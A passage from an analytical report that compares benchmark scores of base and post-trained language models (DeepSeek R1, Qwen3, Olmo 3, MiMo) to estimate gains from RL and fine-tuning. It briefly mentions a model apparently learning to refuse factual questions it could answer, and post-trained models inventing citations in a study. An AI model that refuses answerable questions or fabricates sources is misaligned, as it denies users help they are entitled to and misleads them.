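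To convert GPU-hours into FLOP for a reasoning model from Nvidia, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training achieves 30% of this. The H800 has the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic, so for R1-Zero

101,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP

| Training | GPU-hours | FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
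| Pretraining of V3-Base | 2,664,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3% |
| R1-Zero, SFT data and R1 together | 147,000 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Erdil's earlier estimate for the RL | not used | 6 × 10²³ | 18% |

Even 3% may be too high for R1-Zero. At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 0.21 trillion tokens require about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 2% of pretraining. This estimate omits the computation that relates each new token to all earlier ones. That computation becomes substantial in very long answers, but most attempts must have stopped well short of the length limit. Chips also tend to run further below their peak speed during RL than during pretraining, because a model generates text one token at a time.

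For R1, the 147,000-hour total is a better measure than the 41,000 hours of its own training, since R1's first worked solutions came from R1-Zero. The SFT took little compute. The second SFT dataset contained about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, and three passes through it would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of pretraining compute. None of these figures includes preliminary experiments, such as the trials DeepSeek ran on a smaller model before R1-Zero.

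### R1 compared with V3

Guo and colleagues compare the two finished models on about 20 tests. This selection shows the range of results, in percent:

| Domain | Test | V3 | R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| Competition maths | CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | 43.2 | 78.8 | +35.6 |
| Competition maths | MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
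| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | +8.1 |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU | 88.5 | 90.8 | +2.3 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| Software engineering | Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | +3.7 |
| Recall of obscure facts | SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| Recall of obscure facts | Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 |
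| Following instructions | IFEval | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 |

The biggest gains are on problems like those used in RL, which require a long chain of reasoning and have answers that a rule can check. The RL questions also included 22,000 multiple-choice problems, mostly in chemistry, biology and physics, which resemble those in GPQA Diamond. The 12-point gain on GPQA Diamond is therefore weak evidence of how well the training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

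Some gains were small because V3 had little room to improve. On MATH-500, V3 already answered 90% of the questions correctly. R1 eliminated 72% of the remaining errors, slightly more than the 67% it eliminated on AIME 2024, although the gain in points was far smaller. Limited room explains the small gain on MMLU less well, because R1 eliminated only 20% of V3's errors there. Guo and colleagues suggest that V3 may already have been close to its limit on MMLU's science and maths questions. The gains on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were larger and came mainly from maths and physics.

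DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering., Guo and colleagues report that they did not apply it on a large scale because long evaluations slowed training down. Checking a repair to a large program means running its tests, which takes much longer than checking a maths answer. The RL data did include 8,000 bug-fixing problems, and the SFT data included program repair. Still, R1's recipe achieved its 7-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in software projects, with limited RL on such tasks. That gain would be a poor guide to a model whose developer had done much more RL on software.

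The two losses are less certain than the large gains. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so the 2.8-point loss is only about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the scores as independent. The loss on Chinese SimpleQA depends on which of DeepSeek's own figures we use for V3. It is 4.3 points if V3 scored 68.0%, but 1.1 points if V3 scored 64.8%, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives.

Most of V3's other scores are identical in the two papers, which suggests that Guo and colleagues reused them. The original tests limited V3's answers to 8,192 tokens each, while R1's limit was 32,768. The lower limit may have cut short a few of V3's answers to hard maths problems, although a chat model rarely writes that much.

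Contamination could also inflate a gain if post-training exposed R1 to test questions that V3 had not seen. DeepSeek took the maths problems for post-training only from competitions held before 2023, and removed any text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases, so they also tested the models on one of the AIME 2025 exams, which was held after R1's release. V3 solved 3.3 of the 15 problems on average and R1 solved 11.3, a difference of 53 percentage points, which is larger than the difference on AIME 2024. Fifteen problems are too few to show that the gain is larger on new questions, but leaked questions clearly do not account for most of the gain.

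### A different baseline gives a different gain

During R1-Zero's training, its AIME 2024 score rose 62 points, from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 finishes slightly higher than R1-Zero but only 41 points above V3, because V3's post-training had already raised its score about 24 points above the base model's. Using V3 as the "before" model would underestimate the effect of RL on this test by a third.

The 62-point gain depends on which version of DeepSeek's paper we use. The first version gives R1-Zero's final score as 71.0%, which would make the gain 55 points. The gain also depends on whether 15.6% is a fair score for V3-Base, given how often researchers have tested base models badly.

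R1-Zero's prompt does not seem to have held the base model back, based on a rough comparison of math scores. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 55% to 90% on the hardest of five levels and from about 78% to 95% on the next hardest. If it started at 78% or higher on the three easier levels, it started above 70% overall. V3-Base scored 61.6% on the full MATH test, from which MATH-500 is drawn, with four solved examples in the prompt. The comparison would not hold if R1-Zero's first recorded scores came after some training.

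Whether R1 improved at instruction following depends on the baseline. On IFEval, it scored 25 points above V3-Base, which scored 58.6%, but 3 points below V3. R1-Zero scored 46.6%, 12 points below V3-Base. Its rewards didn't encourage it to follow instructions about the form of an answer, apart from using the two tags.

Many of the other base scores are missing or hard to compare. On MMLU-Pro, V3-Base scored 64.4%, but DeepSeek put five solved examples in the prompt and picked the option the model gave the highest probability. DeepSeek gave R1 no examples and had it write out its answers. The 20-point difference therefore combines the effect of training with a change of method. On LiveCodeBench, V3-Base scored 19.4% with three solved examples, on questions from a different period. DeepSeek gives no score for V3-Base on GPQA Diamond, so converting the full gain on that test into pretraining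 compute requires testing the base model first.

### Which stage moved which test

Guo and colleagues also tested the intermediate checkpoints. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last row below, measures how often a judge model prefers a checkpoint's answers to those of a reference model.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
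| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 directly measures how much RL on reasoning problems adds after a little SFT. This RL added 15 points on AIME, 6 on LiveCodeBench and 5 on GPQA Diamond, but almost nothing on IFEval. The final round of RL, from Dev3 to R1, rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones. It added 25 points on AlpacaEval and 5 on IFEval, but less than 2 on AIME. Chinese SimpleQA fell by 3 points in this round, probably because the model had learned to refuse some questions.

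Scores on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several languages, improved most between Dev2 and Dev3. Guo and colleagues attribute this gain to the software engineering examples in the second SFT set. R1-Zero scored 12.2% on the test, against V3's 49.6%. The gap probably reflects format as much as programming skill, because the test requires edits in a precise layout that R1-Zero was never trained to produce.

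The table is easy to misread as a single model improving from left to right. Because DeepSeek returned to V3-Base to make Dev3, the path that R1's weights actually took on AIME was

15.6 (V3-Base) → 78.1 (Dev3, after SFT) → 79.8 (R1, after RL)

By this accounting, SFT added 62.5 points and RL added 1.7. Yet R1-Zero gained 62.3 points from RL alone. The two results are compatible because the SFT examples included solutions written by Dev2, which had acquired much of its skill through RL. Dev1 had also benefited from earlier RL. It reached 59.0% after SFT on only a few thousand examples, which were correct answers from R1-Zero that DeepSeek had rewritten in a more readable style. An analyst who knew only that R1's last RL round added 1.7 points would wrongly conclude that RL barely mattered for maths.

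GPQA Diamond is one of the few tests on which R1-Zero outscores R1, by 75.8% to 71.5%. R1 was trained on a separate branch rather than from R1-Zero, so the later stages did not damage R1-Zero's ability. That branch began with Dev1, which scored only 66.1%, and the subsequent stages closed about half of the gap to R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues attribute Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of examples in the first SFT round. They also suggest that R1-Zero's raw reasoning, which mixes languages and is hard to read, may have advantages that are lost when people reshape it for human readers.

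The evidence that R1 is worse than R1-Zero is mixed. R1-Zero leads by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which is about 8 or 9 of the 198 questions. The first version of the paper reports 73.3% for R1-Zero, which would reduce the lead to less than 2 points. R1-Zero also beats R1 on the Chinese olympiad, by 88.1% to 78.8%, but R1 is slightly ahead on AIME and MATH-500.

### Why V3 is an impure baseline

V3's SFT data drew on answers from an earlier version of R1, so V3 is not a clean baseline. Those answers were accurate but long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models for domains such as maths and programming to combine that accuracy with a shorter, clearer style. It then fine-tuned V3 on the specialists' best answers.

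DeepSeek measured the effect of this kind of distillation, but on its previous model, DeepSeek-V2.5. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, distillation raised V2.5's score from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500 and from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench. The 8.6-point gain on MATH-500 is larger than the 7.1-point difference between V3 and R1 on that test.

V3 is a stronger model than V2.5 and had less room to improve, so distillation may have added fewer points to its score. If distillation removed about a third of V3's errors, as it did with V2.5, V3 would have scored roughly 85% without it, and R1's advantage would be 12 points instead of 7. The correction would matter much less on LiveCodeBench, where R1 already leads by close to 30 points.

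V3 also influenced R1. DeepSeek reused parts of V3's SFT data for R1's non-reasoning examples, and used V3 to rewrite R1-Zero's solutions for the first SFT round and to judge some of the answers for the second. R1's scores on tests of writing or instruction following therefore reflect some of V3's strengths.

V3-Base avoids these problems, but its pretraining data included answers generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data, but that some of the web pages contained many such answers. The data ends in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so these answers presumably came from ordinary chat models. The data also contained a lot of maths and code, which Guo and colleagues believe helped the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

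Like the synthetic data in Qwen3's pretraining, the answers from OpenAI's models could have made the uplift smaller or larger. DeepSeek did not train a second base model without the pages containing those answers, so nobody can tell which effect was stronger. The figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP also excludes the compute OpenAI used to train the models that generated the answers.

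## Do Qwen, Olmo and other families show the same gains?

The domains rank by gain in much the same order as they did for DeepSeek. From base to finished model, maths improves a great deal and factual recall improves little or not at all. The size of the gains and how much RL contributes to them vary between families.

### Qwen3

The Qwen team published scores for the base and finished versions of its largest Qwen3 model, which has 235 billion parameters. Only five tests appear in both sets of scores. The finished model's scores are for thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers.

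| Domain | Test | Base | Thinking mode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | MATH (base), MATH-500 (finished) | 71.8 | 98.0 | Different question sets |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA | 47.5 | 71.1 | +23.6 |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU-Redux | 87.4 | 92.7 | +5.3 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | INCLUDE | 73.5 | 78.7 | +5.2 |
| Broad knowledge, 14 languages | MMMLU | 86.7 | 84.3 | −2.4 |

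None of these differences isolates the effect of training. GPQA comes closest because both versions wrote out their reasoning, although the prompt and answer length changed. On the three knowledge tests, the base model saw five solved examples and apparently answered without writing out its reasoning, while the trained model reasoned first. Those three differences are therefore unsuitable for calibration.

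For all eight Qwen3 sizes, subtracting the base model's score from the trained model's gives a loss of 1.3 to 7.1 points on MMMLU and a gain of 1.6 to 8.4 points on INCLUDE. Both tests measure knowledge in many languages, so if post-training had erased such knowledge, INCLUDE scores should have fallen too. A change in test conditions is a more likely cause. The Qwen team tested the finished models on only a tenth of the questions, and removing the solved examples from the prompt may have lowered scores more on one test than on the other.

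An experiment on Qwen3-8B gives a much cleaner measure of RL. Qwen Team took a checkpoint that had learned to imitate larger models' answers and trained it further with RL on maths and coding problems only. Its score rose from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024 and from 42.0% to 52.9% on LiveCodeBench, but only from 86.4% to 86.9% on MMLU-Redux. It also rose from 55.6% to 61.3% on GPQA Diamond, a science test, although the RL run contained no science questions. A second copy of the checkpoint, trained to match a larger model's probabilities instead, beat the RL version on all six tests in the experiment and took 1,800 GPU-hours, compared with 17,920 for RL.

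The available comparison for Qwen3.5, the 2026 generation, covers tool use. Oh and colleagues tested pairs of base and finished models from Qwen3.5 and three other families, with thinking switched off for Qwen3.5. The finished models generally did better than the base models on a single attempt. Here too, the base models' scores depend heavily on the test procedure. A light tool-use framework raised the average success of eight base models from the four families on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, from 5.6% to 15.6%.

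### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 allows a closer look because the Allen Institute released a checkpoint after every training stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe for the reasoning models. The team began with SFT on about 2.25 million examples, many with long reasoning. Next came preference training on 200,000 pairs of answers, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the better answer and Qwen3-0.6B the worse. The last stage was RL on about 105,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction following and general chat. After the first release, the team extended the 32-billion-parameter model's RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps, which produced Olmo 3.1.

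| Test (32B model) | Base | SFT | Preference training | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.8 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | – | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | – | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | – | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | – | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| MMLU | 76.2 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | – | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
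| IFEval | – | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | – | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | – | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

On MATH, the finished model scores 52.4 points above the base, with SFT accounting for 51.8 of those points and RL for 0.3. On MMLU, SFT accounts for 9.1 points of the 10.2-point gain and RL for 1.2. Ettinger and colleagues tested the base model with a different prompt and a smaller token budget than the later checkpoints, so the SFT figures also include the effects of those changes. A model already at 96% on MATH also can't show much further gain from any method.

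Harder tests leave more room for improvement. On AIME 2025, the score rose 11.9 points in the stages after SFT, and 7.4 of those points came from RL. The institute's results don't include a base score for this test, but if the base model could solve 10% of the problems, RL would account for about 11% of the total gain.

As with Qwen3, the SFT share includes some of what RL had taught other models, because most of the reasoning in the SFT examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. However, imitation can pass on only so much. When Ettinger and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter development model more SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers, its average over ten tests fell from 70.3% to 64.5%. When they instead used the same answers as the preferred ones in preference pairs, the average rose to 72.9%.

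How much RL adds also depends on the training that comes before it. On AIME 2025, the 7B model gained 4.8 points from RL when it directly followed SFT, but only 1.5 when preference training came in between. On LiveCodeBench, the model gained 2.9 points in the first case and lost 1.7 in the second. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Still, the results suggest that preference training and RL teach partly the same things, and that the shared gains are attributed to whichever stage comes first.

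### A second split, from MiMo-7B

Xiaomi's MiMo-7B is the simplest case for dividing the total gain between SFT and RL, because Xiaomi reports AIME 2024 scores for the base model and all three models trained from it. The base model scored 32.9%, the SFT model 58.7%, and the model that had RL after SFT 68.2%. SFT therefore contributed 73% of the 35-point gain and RL 27%. RL applied directly to the base model raised the score to 56.4%, a gain of 23.5 points, about two and a half times what RL added after SFT.

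On MATH-500, Xiaomi reports 37.4% for the base model and 93.6% after zero-RL. The base score is hard to believe as a measure of skill, because a model that solves a third of AIME's competition problems should solve well over a third of the much easier MATH problems. Ettinger and colleagues got a similar score, 35.2%, for the same base model on MATH, so the cause is probably the usual way of prompting base models on this test rather than a mistake by Xiaomi. Much of the 56-point gain may come from learning to write longer solutions in a form the grading program accepts.

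The Allen Institute also released zero-RL models, all with 7 billion parameters. It trained separate versions on maths, code, instruction following and a general mix, after removing RL questions that overlapped with the pretraining data. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compares some of them with their base model. The versions trained only on instruction following or only on code improved on one accuracy measure but not on another. On the first, the instruction-following version rose from 44% to 46% and the code version from 44% to 47%. On the second, both fell from 73% to 72%.

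A table of results by training stage can mislead if the test conditions change between stages. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports results after each stage for a small model that went through three rounds of RL. Its developers raised the answer limit from 61,440 to 126,976 tokens for the last two columns, so the gain between the second RL round and the SFT that followed includes the benefit of the higher limit.

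### Which domains gain from RL

The table below shows only the percentage points that an RL stage added to the score of the checkpoint just before it. For both Olmo columns, that checkpoint is the preference-trained model. Where Qwen Team and the Allen Institute used different versions of a test, the row groups them by domain.

| Domain | Test | Qwen3-8B, RL on maths and code | Qwen3-32B, general RL | Olmo 3 7B, mixed RL | Olmo 3.1 32B, mixed RL |
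|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 | +12.6 | −0.5 | −3.0 | +4.6 |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | +12.7 | – | +1.9 | +7.4 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | +10.9 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| Science questions | GPQA | +5.7 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU or MMLU-Redux | +0.5 | −0.1 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Factual recall | PopQA | – | – | −1.0 | −6.1 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | – | +6.6 | +12.3 | +13.2 |
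| Writing and chat | AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard | – | +4.4 | +1.5 | −9.5 |

Maths scores rose more than code scores, and code scores more than science scores, in Qwen3-8B and the larger Olmo model. DeepSeek's round of RL on reasoning problems produced the same order. The smaller Olmo model only partly fits this order, because its two AIME results point in opposite directions.

The second column shows that this order reflects what developers reward rather than something inherent in RL. Qwen3-32B had already been trained with RL on reasoning problems. Its final RL stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, keeping to a format and calling tools. Scores on IFEval and the chat test rose, while scores in maths, code and science stayed flat or fell. The Qwen Team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted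 that loss in exchange for broader ability.

Olmo's large gains in instruction following come from training on prompts very similar to those in the tests. About 29% of its RL prompts required answers to meet specific constraints, which the institute drew from IFEval and IFBench's training set. The 34-point rise on IFBench is real, but part of it comes from what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. A developer who put less weight on such prompts would not see the same gain.

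Some of the smaller differences in the table are indistinguishable from noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on 14 models to see how much scores vary between runs. The standard deviation was 1.5 points on GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, but only 0.2 on MMLU and PopQA. The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is about 1.4 times as large, so the larger Olmo model's 0.9-point loss on GPQA is well within the noise, while its 6-point loss on PopQA is far too large to be explained by it.

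Preference training raised the PopQA score by 4 points, and RL then lowered it by more than that. RL also erased all of preference training's gain on AlpacaEval. The difference between the base and final checkpoints therefore doesn't reliably show what any one stage did on these two benchmarks.

One factual measure gets much worse after post-training. Naboulsi found invented citations in 4.8% of answers from base models and 56.7% of answers from post-trained ones. The study's automated judge tended to err towards calling real works fabricated, so these rates may be too high. The rise also may not reflect any loss of knowledge, because a base model that gives few citations has few chances to invent one.

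There is little evidence on longer practical writing. *How2Everything* (2026) scores models on writing step-by-step procedures. The final base version of OLMo 2 1B scores 6.4 and the post-trained version scores 6.0, so post-training as a whole did not raise the score. This is only one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Why families start from different places

Some families have less to gain because their base models already do well. Ettinger and colleagues tested many base models with the same software, which removes one source of disagreement between the figures developers report.

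| Base model | MATH | HumanEval (code) | MMLU, science and technical subjects | Natural Questions (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 51.6 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.9 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 40.0 | 49.1 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| MiMo 7B | 35.2 | 57.0 | 63.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2 | 40.4 | 55.7 | 36.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.1 | 16.3 | 53.2 | 37.4 |

The base models' scores differ by more than 30 points in maths and more than 50 in code, but by only 6 in factual recall, where the models weakest at maths score highest. Two families could therefore reach the same maths score after training even though their gains differed by 30 points.

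Even with the same software, a few base scores are probably low because the software couldn't read the answers, as with Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano base scores 82.3% on GSM8K but 4.5% on MATH, and IBM's Granite 3.3 base scores 0.0% on HumanEval but 48.5% on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks.

Much of the real difference arises late in pretraining. After an ordinary first stage of 5.9 trillion tokens, the 7B Olmo 3 model scored 12.2% on MATH. The institute then trained it on another 100 billion tokens of selected data, a stage known as midtraining. This added less than 2% to the token count, but the score more than tripled to 41.4%. The institute had included instructions and examples of written-out reasoning in the new data to prepare the model for post-training.

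The institute counts midtraining as part of making the base model. If it had published the earlier checkpoint as the base, the uplift on MATH would have been 28 points higher for the same finished model. *How2Everything* found a similar jump for OLMo 2 7B, whose score for writing procedures rose from 10.4 to 22.3 during midtraining.

### Rewards that should teach nothing

Model families also differed when trained with worthless rewards. *Spurious Rewards*, the 2025 study with the low Qwen2.5-Math-7B baseline discussed earlier, trained that model several times with the same RL procedure, changing only the reward. Rewarding only wrong answers raised its MATH-500 score by about 24 points, slightly more than random rewards did and about 5 points less than rewarding correct answers did.

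Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models trained in the same way gained from correct rewards but mostly gained little or nothing from the spurious ones, and some got worse. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on OLMo 2, also found consistent improvements from RL with correct rewards.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the difference to a habit Qwen2.5-Math picked up in pretraining. The model often reasons about a maths problem by writing Python code, without running it, and its answers tend to be right more often when it writes code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from about 65% to over 90%. Models that lacked a similarly useful habit could not gain in this way.

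Random rewards can amplify what a model already tends to do because the RL algorithm limits, or "clips", how far one update can change the probability of a token. Averaged over many attempts, the rewards alone would push each answer up as often as down. But clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, so the updates don't cancel out. When the researchers removed the effect of clipping, the gains from random rewards disappeared.

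Correcting the low baseline cuts the gain from wrong rewards to about 9 points. It does not change the 7-point gap between correct and random rewards, because both runs started from the same model. That gap is the safest estimate of how much the information in the reward added on this test. An uplift used to estimate compute should also include the rest of the gain, because an undisclosed model's score will include it too. But an uplift that comes mostly from behavior specific to one model family is unlikely to carry over to another.

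### Test questions in the training data

Ettinger and colleagues at least partly favour another explanation, warning that test questions in a model's midtraining data can make spurious rewards work as well as true ones. If a model was trained on the questions, RL may only have to make it more likely to reproduce what it memorized.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu et al., 2025) tested directly whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized MATH-500 questions, by giving it the first 60% of each one and having it continue the text. It reproduced the remaining 40% exactly for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated questions, many of which can't be solved without the missing part. On problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models, it completed no questions exactly.

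This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data contained many of the MATH-500 questions. That isn't surprising, since the questions had been public since 2021 and appear in many places on the web. The evidence doesn't show how much of the model's score comes from memory, because a model can memorize a question and still be able to solve it.

To test whether RL works without contamination, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate long arithmetic problems that no website could have contained. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on these problems, while random and wrong rewards did not. The result supports their view that the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500 came from memorization. It doesn't quite rule out the rival explanation, since long arithmetic is a different kind of task and the habit of writing code may help less there.

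Gains on newer questions are the best evidence that RL does more for maths than help models recite memorised answers. In the Qwen Team's experiment on the 8B model, RL added 12.6 points on AIME 2024 and 12.7 on AIME 2025, which was held about three months before the Qwen3 report came out. The model scored 12 points lower on the newer problems both before and after RL, so that gap doesn't affect the measured gain, whether it came from greater difficulty or less contamination. Olmo 3.1 gained more from RL on the newer problems than on the older ones, and DeepSeek's models passed a similar check.

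The results for Qwen2.5 itself are weaker. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that RL on maths after SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 6.5 points on MATH-500, 3.5 on AIME 2024 and 1.5 on AIME 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, but each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so the 2-point difference between the AIME gains is too small to be evidence of contamination. The larger gain on MATH-500 could simply be because its problems are easier.

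### How contamination moves an uplift

Suppose that a fraction m of the test questions appeared in the training data. Write r for the model's accuracy on those questions and s for its accuracy on the rest, with subscript 1 before post-training and 2 after it. The measured uplift is then

U = m(r₂ − r₁) + (1 − m)(s₂ − s₁)

A test with no leaked questions would measure only s₂ − s₁. If half the questions had leaked and post-training raised accuracy on unseen questions from 40% to 60%, the true uplift would be 20 points.

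- If the base model already answers every leaked question from memory, and the finished model does too, the first term is zero. The measured uplift is 10 points, half the true figure.
- If the base model gets half of the leaked questions right, and post-training makes it recall them all, the measured uplift is 35 points.

When test questions leak into the training data, the bias in the measured uplift depends on which checkpoint makes better use of them. A leak in the pretraining data reaches both checkpoints and can bias the uplift in either direction. The uplift will be too small if a few-shot prompt lets the base model reproduce the answers. If the base model has memorized the answers but the test fails to elicit them, the uplift will be too large because it includes the gain from retrieving them after RL. When the questions leak only into the post-training data, the base model doesn't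 benefit, so the uplift is almost always too large.

Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 could fall on either side depending on how the tester prompts the base model, so it is a poor pair for calibration, even though researchers have studied it more than almost any other. The Olmo models have the advantage of public training data, which anyone can search for the test questions to measure m directly.

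## How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

Even on questions that neither checkpoint has seen, part of an uplift comes from the longer answers that RL teaches a model to write. Longer answers use more inference compute, which is the computation used each time someone runs the model. An uplift measured without a token limit therefore mixes the effects of training and inference compute.

Giving both checkpoints the same token limit does not make their answers equally long. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL alone and allowed both models 8,192 tokens per answer. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model scored 10.0% and the RL model 19.3%, but the RL model's answers were about twice as long, averaging 6,504 tokens compared with 3,248 for the base model.

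### Why the order of the steps matters

Suppose a tester can measure both models at a short and a long answer length. Writing A for the score, the total gain splits into a training step and a length step:

A(trained, long) − A(base, short) = [A(trained, short) − A(base, short)] + [A(trained, long) − A(trained, short)]

The tester could equally well lengthen the base model's answers first and then switch to the trained model:

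A(trained, long) − A(base, short) = [A(base, long) − A(base, short)] + [A(trained, long) − A(base, long)]

Take these invented scores:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 25% |
| Trained model | 30% | 70% |

The total gain is 50 points in either order. If the training step comes first, training accounts for 10 points and length for 40. If the length step comes first, length accounts for 5 and training for 45. The order determines whether 35 of these points are credited to training or to length. Those 35 points require both the training and the extra tokens, so they can't be attributed to either one alone.

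The experiment on Qwen3-4B suggests that this joint part is large. About 12% of the base model's AIME responses ended without a final answer. If they had all finished and been right as often as the rest, the base score would have risen by about 1.4 points, compared with the RL gain of 9.3. The base model mostly stops well before the length limit, so raising the limit alone would raise its score little.

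Zhang, Lu and colleagues then changed what the base model wrote without retraining it. Forcing every answer to open with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised the score to 13.2%, or 35% of the RL gain. In another test, they inserted the RL model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This recovered about 90% of the gain and nearly doubled the average answer length, to 6,217 tokens, so length is partly a result of what RL taught rather than a separate source of the gain.

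### One dataset, two readings

The best-known attempts to measure how much of the gain comes from longer answers use Anthropic's Claude models, whose weights are not public. Epoch AI assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Anthropic had described 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't confirm it.

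Epoch AI treated the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 with thinking off as the effect of training, and the further improvement with thinking on as the effect of inference compute. The two contributions were roughly equal when measured as compute-equivalent gains.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the same data and assumed pair in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted scores against the average number of output tokens on a logarithmic scale. The results for 3.7 at different thinking budgets lie close to a straight line, with 3.5 slightly below it. Ord called the gap between 3.5's score and the line at the same token count the RL boost. He attributed the rest of the gain, from that point along the line to the longest answers, to inference. On MATH level 5, the hardest part of the MATH benchmark, those answers were up to 30 times as long as 3.5's.

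| Test | RL boost at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems in the style of AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from 3.7 with thinking off, which writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5. Epoch AI attributes the entire gain between these two models to training, although it lists the extra length as a caveat. Ord attributes the part of the gain that comes from the extra tokens to inference.

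In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reports that a hundredfold increase in tokens raises Claude 3.7's score on an AIME-style test from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, making answers two to three times as long would add roughly 9 to 14 points. Adding those points to the 4-point RL boost on Mock AIME would raise training's share of the gain from 8% to between 27% and 37%.

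The units may explain some of the remaining difference. Ord divides up a gain measured in percentage points, whereas Epoch AI divides up a gain expressed as a multiple of pretraining compute. Percentage points convert into compute at different rates along the S-shaped curve, so the same scores can give different shares.

### Objections to Ord's split

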